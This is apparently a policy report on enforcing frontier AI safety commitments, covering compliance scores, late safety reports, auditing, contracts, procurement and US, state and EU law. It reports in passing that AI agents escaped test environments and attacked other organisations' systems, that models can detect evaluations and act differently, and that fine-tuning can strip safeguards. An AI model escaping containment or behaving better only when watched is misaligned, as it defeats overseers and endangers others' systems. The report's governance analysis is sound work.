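Wang and colleagues checked 16 companies against the eight commitments from 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Many disagreements came from vague wording, such as the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams.

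The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent.

| Indicator | Companies that publicly showed they met it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Belong to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses the model is not suited to | 15 |
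| Use a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for every risk the commitments name | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep or helped to sell the product. Every developer wants to advertise what its model can do. All 16 met the forum indicator by joining a single government consortium. The highest-scoring commitment, at 92 per cent, was marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no models that generate either, and many of those got the points for that reason. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

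Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The average is 17 per cent in the study's abstract but 22.9 per cent in its results section. The lower figure fits the scores better. Three companies met two of the three indicators and two others can have met only one each, which makes eight points out of a possible 48, or 17 per cent. Companies also scored poorly, at 34 per cent, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

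These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company with excellent security could score zero because it keeps the details secret for good reason. The method can also be generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Because nobody scored the companies before July 2023, the study cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. A company that already tested its models got the same point as one that started testing because it had signed.

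The six Frontier Model Forum members took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 for the rest. The Forum seems to attract better performers, whereas Responsible Care tended to attract the more polluting companies. But the Forum's members are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports. Some of the other companies hardly build frontier models, so Apple's and Palantir's low scores on protecting model weights are much weaker evidence of danger than Meta's.

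In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an assessment that covered more than disclosure. A panel of outside experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The Institute has called for limits on AI development and the graders used judgement, but they ranked the leading companies much as Wang and colleagues had.

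### Late and missing safety reports

The promise to publish information about safety tests is the easiest to check. Developers usually describe these tests in a document called a system card or model card, and outsiders can see at once whether it exists.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, but did not publish a model card for about three weeks. Google said the release was experimental and that a card would come when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, and the first card had few details. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

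OpenAI published the system card for deep research, a tool that writes long reports from web sources, more than three weeks after it began selling access. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The wording of the 2023 commitments gives that explanation some support, since they covered only models more powerful than a company's best. Google could not give the same explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was more powerful than its earlier models.

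xAI had the weakest record. It brought a draft framework to the Paris summit in February 2025, but the draft applied only to unspecified future models. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date, and published one in August. In July it had released Grok 4 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but the public saw no results until a model card appeared the next month.

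All of these lapses came to light, and journalists and researchers noticed most of them within days, but the only consequence for the companies was bad publicity. The US National Institutes of Health asked researchers to deposit their papers in its archive, which is about as easy to check as publishing a model card. Most ignored the request until it became a condition of their grants. No one could similarly withhold something Google or xAI needed until the company published its report.

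Other promises are much harder to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and said the work would continue in other groups. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received its promised share. Only OpenAI knew how its computers were used, so outsiders learned of the problem when insiders left and spoke up.

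### Which promises contain an enforcement tool

| Promise | Who can check | What follows a breach | Enforcement tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Anyone, from what companies publish | Criticism | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Anyone, from what companies publish | Criticism, perhaps at the next summit | None |
| Company safety frameworks | The company's own staff and board | The company decides, and may change the rule | Internal inspection |
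| Frontier Model Forum | Other members | No procedure for suspension or expulsion | Entry criteria and an information-sharing agreement |
| White House accord, 2026 | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No stated penalty | Inspection by people outside the development team |

Inspection is the only strong tool on the list. None of the promises puts a company's membership, money or credentials at risk, and none gives an outsider a contract to enforce. Inspection alone raises the chance that someone finds a breach, but *p* is the chance that someone both finds a breach and punishes it. If the accord's auditors find nine breaches in ten but the company's directors act on only one in ten of them, *p* is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent.

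Much therefore depends on the directors, who can delay a product or dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, accusing him of not being consistently candid. Nearly all the staff signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace any director who sides with the auditor.

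## Which tools could make AI safety commitments binding

A company's directors may not act on an audit, so a safety commitment needs someone outside the company who can make a breach cost the company more than it gains. The deterrence condition gives a rough idea of how large that cost must be. The dollar figures in this example are illustrative because developers do not publish what a few weeks' head start is worth to them.

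Suppose a developer has promised to finish certain safety tests before every release, but could earn an extra $1 billion by skipping them and launching a model early. Its membership of an industry body is worth $20 million a year, and it could keep 80 per cent of that value outside the body. Expulsion would therefore cost it $4 million a year, or $40 million in total with a discount factor of 0.9. If the chance of punishment is only 9 per cent, as in the example of directors who ignore most of their auditor's findings, the expected loss is $3.6 million.

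| Industry body | Expected loss from skipping the tests |
|---|---|
| As described | $3.6 million |
| It also finds and punishes every breach | $40 million |
| Its benefits are also unavailable elsewhere | $200 million |
| Those benefits are also worth $100 million a year, not $20 million | $1 billion, equal to the gain |

Better inspection alone would not close the gap. Either membership has to be worth far more to developers than it is now, or the penalty has to come from outside the association, such as from a court, a customer or a regulator. A developer that expects the next few years to decide who leads the industry is even harder to deter, because it cares less about the years after that. With a discount factor of 0.5, $20 million a year is worth $40 million in total instead of $200 million.

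Staff can add a penalty that the formula leaves out by quitting. In early September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). A developer whose best researchers leave over a broken promise may lose more than any association could take away. But many of those researchers own shares that gain value when the company moves fast.

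### Expulsion from an industry body

A developer could leave the Frontier Model Forum today as easily as banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, and could keep publishing the same safety framework.

Expulsion would hurt a developer only if someone outside the body required membership, as federal law requires brokers to join FINRA. A government could buy only from members; an insurer could require membership, as the nuclear industry's insurer does; or Congress could limit any antitrust protection to members in good standing.

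Even then, a body with six members might not dare to expel one, and smaller penalties would be easier to use. The body could suspend a member's vote and publish the finding, but keep it in the channel for urgent warnings. The body could also let a panel of outsiders decide, since rivals may go easy on a member they depend on or punish one they want to hold back.

### Inspection and shared liability

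The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the closest precedent for inspection, because people outside the inspected company see the grades it gives and can act on them. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants AI auditors to report to a federal agency rather than to the leaders of the company they audit, according to The News International.

Reactor owners also have to pay for one another's accidents, but no US law makes Google pay if an OpenAI model does damage. Developers could take on a similar obligation by contract. Suppose that six of them each agreed to pay up to $500 million towards the damage from an accident at any of them, and that one careless member had a 2 per cent chance a year of causing such an accident. Each of the other five would face an expected cost of $10 million a year. If inspections halved the risk, the five would together save an expected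 $25 million a year, about a quarter of INPO's whole budget in 2010.

Nuclear utilities seldom competed for the same customers, while AI developers compete for customers, staff and secrets. INPO borrows inspectors from other utilities, but few AI companies would let a rival's engineers spend two weeks inside their laboratories. An AI inspectorate could employ only permanent staff and, like INPO, let insurers read its grades without copying them. It would then have to hire people the developers also want, probably for less money.

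Unlike a reactor, an AI model can also behave better because inspectors are watching. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and argues that even full access to their weights and training records does not solve this. But INPO mostly watches people, and AI inspectors could do the same, checking whether managers act on warnings and whether a test environment really is cut off from the internet. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that was not fully cut off.

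### Who checks the auditors, and who pays them

The accord leaves open who may audit a developer and what independence means. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of auditors' work. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both writers' firms sell audits and would profit from such rules, so evidence from people who do not sell audits matters more.

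Some of the best evidence on auditing comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. Checking an AI auditor would be harder, because it is easier to repeat a chimney reading than a judgement about what a model might do.

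California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". It lets a developer pay its verifier market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out audits related to compliance with state law.

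Legislators loosened the bill's rule on auditors taking jobs with clients before passing it (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

The developer still chooses its auditor under these laws. An auditor that earns, say, $5 million a year from one client would risk losing future work worth $50 million, at the same discount factor of 0.9, if it gave that client a failing audit. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, would remove most of that pressure.

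BSA, the software industry's trade association, opposed SB 813 as premature because methods for auditing AI are still developing. It also said the bill did too little to ensure that verifiers were competent. The first objection has some merit, but waiting would not prevent poor audits, because the companies that signed the accord are to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, at least a year before California has to decide who is qualified.

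Developers also need a reason to seek a certificate. The first version of SB 813 would have given certified developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm their models caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version only had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless a victim proved otherwise, as the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case and doesn't require developers to have one. Victims keep their rights, but developers have much less reason to seek a strict audit.

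### A contract that someone can enforce

An AI version of the Bangladesh Accord would need someone with a reason to bring claims under it. Large business customers could fill this role, since a model that escapes a test environment could attack their systems. A safety organisation could also sign on the public's behalf, as the unions signed for factory workers.

An arbitrator could easily check three duties: publishing a model's safety report no later than its release, giving a named evaluator access 30 days before release, and reporting any escape from a test environment within 72 hours. The contract could fix a payment for each day of delay. At an illustrative $1 million a day, Google would have owed about $21 million for its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is probably enough to deter delays, because writing a report on time costs a developer little.

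A promise not to release a dangerous model is harder to put in a contract, because the parties may disagree about what counts as dangerous and the developer gains much more by breaking it. A deposit could match that gain. If a developer paid $2 billion into an account and had a 60 per cent chance of losing it after a breach, the expected loss of $1.2 billion would exceed the $1 billion gain in the earlier example.

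Getting anyone to sign would be hard. Gap and Walmart stayed out of the Bangladesh Accord, whose terms were much milder than a $2 billion deposit, but the Accord took effect without them. Customers do not need to wait for a joint agreement, since a bank or hospital group can ask for such clauses when it next renews a contract.

### Chip makers, cloud companies, insurers and customers

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, so the companies that supply it could act as gatekeepers. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) describes proposals for cloud companies to identify customers who train advanced models, keep records, verify compliance and cut off offenders. He also rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use, and found that commercial products already provide the technical basis for fifteen. This holds only if the company running the model cooperates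 and its users are not very skilled at evading the controls.

Browser makers could drop Entrust because they lost little by doing so. A cloud company that cut off a frontier developer would lose one of its largest customers and, often, part of its own investment. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, as Microsoft has in OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI also train models in their own data centres, so a cloud company's refusal would not stop them. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, signed the White House accord, but nothing in the accord's four layers obliges it to stop supplying a developer that breaks the accord.

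If cloud companies agreed on a common rule for cutting off offenders, that would be a collective refusal to deal, which antitrust law restricts. A statute requiring each company to cut off offenders would be legally safer, and would stop a less careful supplier from winning the business.

Insurers would face less of a conflict of interest, because they pay when something goes wrong. The nuclear industry's insurer insists on inspection, but in November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several US insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it. The US government similarly lost its say over in vitro fertilisation by refusing to fund the research.

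Others are trying to make the risk insurable. Desai mentions a joint service from AICPA, the US accountants' body, and AIUC, a company that sells insurance for AI agents. It combines a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of agents. This approach may suit ordinary losses, such as those from an agent leaking customer records. It is much less likely to work for a catastrophe that costs more than any insurer could pay.

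Business customers can also refuse to buy, and switching is often practical because several companies sell similar models. But their interests only partly match the public's. A bank has good reason to care whether a model leaks data or breaks into other systems, but much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger design a virus.

### Government purchasing

Governments can set conditions on the AI they buy. In March 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his administration to ensure that state purchases of AI protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, according to the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Under the rules, the state asks companies seeking contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to Fox-Sowell. The rules could also require an independent safety audit.

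The Pentagon used the same power against a company's safety limits. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but did not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

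Anthropic said its annualized sales were about $14 billion that month, so it could afford to lose the contract. The supply-chain label was more dangerous because it could drive away private customers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night and said it kept similar limits. Other developers could see from the dispute that a public safety limit might cost them business if the government disliked it.

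An analysis from Fudan University describes a later national security memorandum that tells US agencies to buy from several AI vendors so that they depend less on any one. A buyer with several suppliers can easily drop one for being unsafe, or for setting limits the buyer finds inconvenient. To make purchasing reliably reward safety, Congress would have to write a safety condition into law and tie it to an outside body's finding, as it did when it linked student aid to accreditation.

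### Promises that bind only if rivals comply

A conditional promise is one answer to Jared Kaplan's argument against a company pausing alone. Each company commits to a rule that takes effect only when enough others commit too.

Suppose a six-month pause would cost a developer $2 billion in lost sales if its rivals carried on, but only $300 million if they all paused, and the company values the extra safety from a joint pause at $500 million. It would lose by pausing alone and gain $200 million by pausing with the others, so it should be willing to sign a promise that binds only if they sign too.

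The number of signatures required matters, as the College Sports Commission found. If six AI developers each had an 80 per cent chance of signing, independently of one another, there would be a 26 per cent chance that all six would sign and a 66 per cent chance that at least five would. Requiring only five signatures makes a deal much more likely, but it leaves one developer free to race ahead, probably the one that worries the others most.

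Each company would also need a way to tell whether the others were complying, which is hard when only the developer knows how it uses its own computers. The condition in OpenAI's framework works in the opposite direction, because a careless rival can only weaken OpenAI's standard.

Rivals that agree to pause also risk antitrust suits. A company could avoid some of that risk by making its promise to a government, which would then decide whether enough others had joined.

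Many safety promises need not depend on what competitors do. Containing a model during tests, guarding its weights, reporting incidents and telling the truth about test results all help the public even if competitors do none of them. A developer has a much weaker excuse for making these promises conditional on others than for hesitating to pause alone.

### Deception law and the Federal Trade Commission

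Some promises become enforceable as soon as a company makes them to its customers, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against false claims about a product.

Privacy policies are the best precedent for making AI safety commitments binding. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises by accepting a 20-year order. It paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this sort, so its main power is to respond to a broken promise with an order and then punish violations of that order.

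According to DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026), the FTC now focuses on AI companies that deceive customers, and has moved away from treating AI tools as illegal because someone might misuse them. For example, it acted against a firm that overstated how accurately its software could detect AI-written text. The FTC could take the same approach to companies that break safety promises, if it can show that customers relied on those promises.

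In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena can force a company to hand over internal records, and none of the voluntary commitments gives outsiders that power.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He also called the company a public nuisance in the complaint, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The case followed an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face and could show how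 far deception law applies to safety claims.

A vague claim, such as a promise of "robust" controls, is hard to prove false. A company's lawyers may also respond to deception cases by promising less, since deception law punishes companies for breaking promises but doesn't require them to make any.

### State laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires every developer that trains the largest models and has more than $500 million in yearly revenue to have a safety framework, even if it has made no voluntary promise. The company decides most of what the framework contains but must then follow it. Under the California Legislature's *California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty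 applies to a missing document, an unreported incident or certain false statements.

This makes SB 53 the most direct legal response when a company ignores a voluntary commitment, but the penalty is small. A company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the law covers, takes in almost $1.4 million a day. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and a justification, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

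SB 53 did not cover the first attacks by escaped AI agents, including the one on Hugging Face (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. According to the committee's analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

New York's RAISE Act and a July 2026 Illinois law follow the same model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Penalties in both states rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois goes further on inspection by requiring large developers, from January 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state's attorney general receives the report and can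 sue.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and stricter duties on those that offer the most powerful models. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and prove its compliance some other way.

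Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical company with $20 billion in worldwide sales could be fined up to $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The first test may come soon. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over agents that had escaped from test environments. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the strongest law on the list would not apply to some of the most serious incidents so far.

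### Federal testing and export controls

In May 2026 several developers agreed to let the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine their models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. An executive order in June encouraged developers to give the government 30 days' access. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

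The order created no licence and no penalty. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration has also kept the testing framework's rules private, which has annoyed smaller developers. In September a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the rules are private, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken them.

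The government has much stronger powers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed them back on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

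Export controls can stop a release within days, but they do not enforce a safety commitment, because the government's decision to block a developer need not depend on whether it has kept its promises.

| Measure | What it makes enforceable | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | The truth of claims to customers | FTC and state attorneys general | An order, then fines for breaking it; state penalties vary |
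| SB 53 (California) | Publishing a framework, following it and reporting incidents | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same, from 2027 | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois law | Much the same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Legal duties that the code helps companies meet | European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million; limits on sale |
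| June 2026 order | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Export controls | A ban on supplying a model to foreigners | Commerce Department | Loss of sales; fines and prosecution for defiance |

### Should law strengthen self-regulation or replace it?

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the White House accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Supporters of self-regulation can argue that companies understand their models better than officials do, and can change a standard in weeks when a legislature might take years.

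David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that existing law would already punish companies that neglect security, according to The News International. Safety advocates replied that such laws apply only after the damage is done. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less as the possible harm grows beyond its assets, because the company can lose no more than it owns.

Critics of self-regulation want firmer duties and clearer liability. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that, after industry lobbying, legislators gave up safety and liability provisions to get SB 53 passed. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and described the laboratories' voluntary commitments as the weakest design. He argues that an organisation is accountable only if others can see what it does, make it explain itself and impose consequences. His ratings are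 one analyst's judgement, but the accord clearly does not let others impose consequences.

Some companies support regulation. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the state's two audit laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety rules. A developer that expects to meet a rule anyway benefits when the law imposes it on rivals, so opponents suspect the large companies of wanting to keep newcomers out.

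The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a section on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If Congress did that without passing equivalent duties, companies would no longer face penalties for breaking their own frameworks.

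The records of the chemical and nuclear industries suggest that private inspectors backed by a strong regulator could also work in AI for commitments on containment, security and honest reporting. A promise to hold back a profitable model probably needs a law that binds every developer in the market, because a company has the most reason to break that promise just when it matters.

### Developers outside any pact

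Any agreement among US companies leaves out Mistral in France and the Chinese developers. Many of the companies left out publish their model weights, which anyone can then download, change and run. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

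These gaps limit what a US pact can do. If the leaders refused to release a model with a dangerous ability, people might still be able to download another model with that ability within months. Nobody can recall published weights, and a cloud company cannot cut off someone who runs the model on their own machines. Ansari notes that users can also remove the safeguards trained into a model by training it further. None of the controls he studied was adequate against a determined state.

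That is a strong argument against a lasting pause by US companies alone, but a weaker one against other commitments. Even a few months can give defenders time to fix software before attackers have the same tools. Some followers also train on the outputs of the leaders' models, so a slower frontier might slow them too, though it is hard to say by how much. The agents that attacked other organisations' systems in 2026 came from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, so better containment would have prevented those incidents whatever Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek or Alibaba did.

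A country's laws can reach foreign developers that do business there. The EU's rules apply to a Chinese company that offers a model in Europe, and a US law could cover models sold to American customers. Neither would stop a developer from publishing weights abroad. Only an agreement between governments could do that, and it would need a way to check compliance inside China and the United States. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new campaign that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

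Of all these tools, the European law comes closest to meeting the four conditions for deterrence in the table below.

| Tool, as of December 2026 | Can outsiders find a breach? | Can an outsider punish it? | Does the penalty survive exit? | Can the loss exceed the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum | Partly | No procedure for it | No | No |
| Inspection under the White House accord | Yes, but the company picks the auditor | No | No | No |
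| State credentials for auditors | From 2028 or 2029 | The auditor, but not the developer | Partly | Only if customers insist on an audit |
| Contract with an outside claimant | Yes, if the duty is measurable | Yes, through arbitrators and courts | Yes, until it expires | Yes, with a large deposit |
| Cloud companies, chip makers and insurers | Partly | Yes, often at a high cost to themselves | Yes, unless the developer can supply itself | Yes |
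| Government purchasing | Yes, if it requires an audit | Yes, but it can also punish safety limits | Yes | Rarely |
| Conditional promises | Only with a way to verify compliance | Rivals can resume work | No | Possibly |
| Deception law | Yes, through subpoenas | Yes | Yes | Mainly after an order |
| State frontier AI laws | Partly; Illinois audits start in 2028 | Yes | Yes, while the law still covers the developer | Only for cheap duties |
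| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the developer leaves the EU market | Possibly |
| Export controls | Not tied to any promise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
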